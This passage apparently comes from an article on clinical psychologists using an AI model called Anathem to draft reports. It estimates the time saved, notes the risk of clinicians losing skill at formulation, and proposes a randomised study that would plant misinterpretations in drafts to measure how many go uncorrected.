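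The potential time saving is larger for reports than for notes. Suppose a report takes four hours to write unaided and 90 minutes to check, and half of the drafts need an hour of repair. The average saving would be 240 − (90 + 0.5 × 60) = 120 minutes. But the psychologist spends part of those four hours deciding how the scores, the history and the interview fit together. If the model supplies that explanation, this thinking gets done only if the psychologist does it while checking the draft. One clinician in the first London study worried that relying on Anathem could erode the skill of writing psychiatric formulations, the passages that explain a patient's problems.

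Gavazzi's advice to think first and consult the model second could reduce this risk. The psychologist would write down the diagnosis and the main reasons for it before asking for a draft. To test whether this works, researchers could randomly assign psychologists to write reports unaided, edit a complete draft, or record their conclusions first and then edit. They would need to measure the total time until the report is signed, and have an independent psychologist compare the signed reports with the original scores and recordings. Planting a few plausible misinterpretations in the drafts would show how many the psychologists fail to correct.
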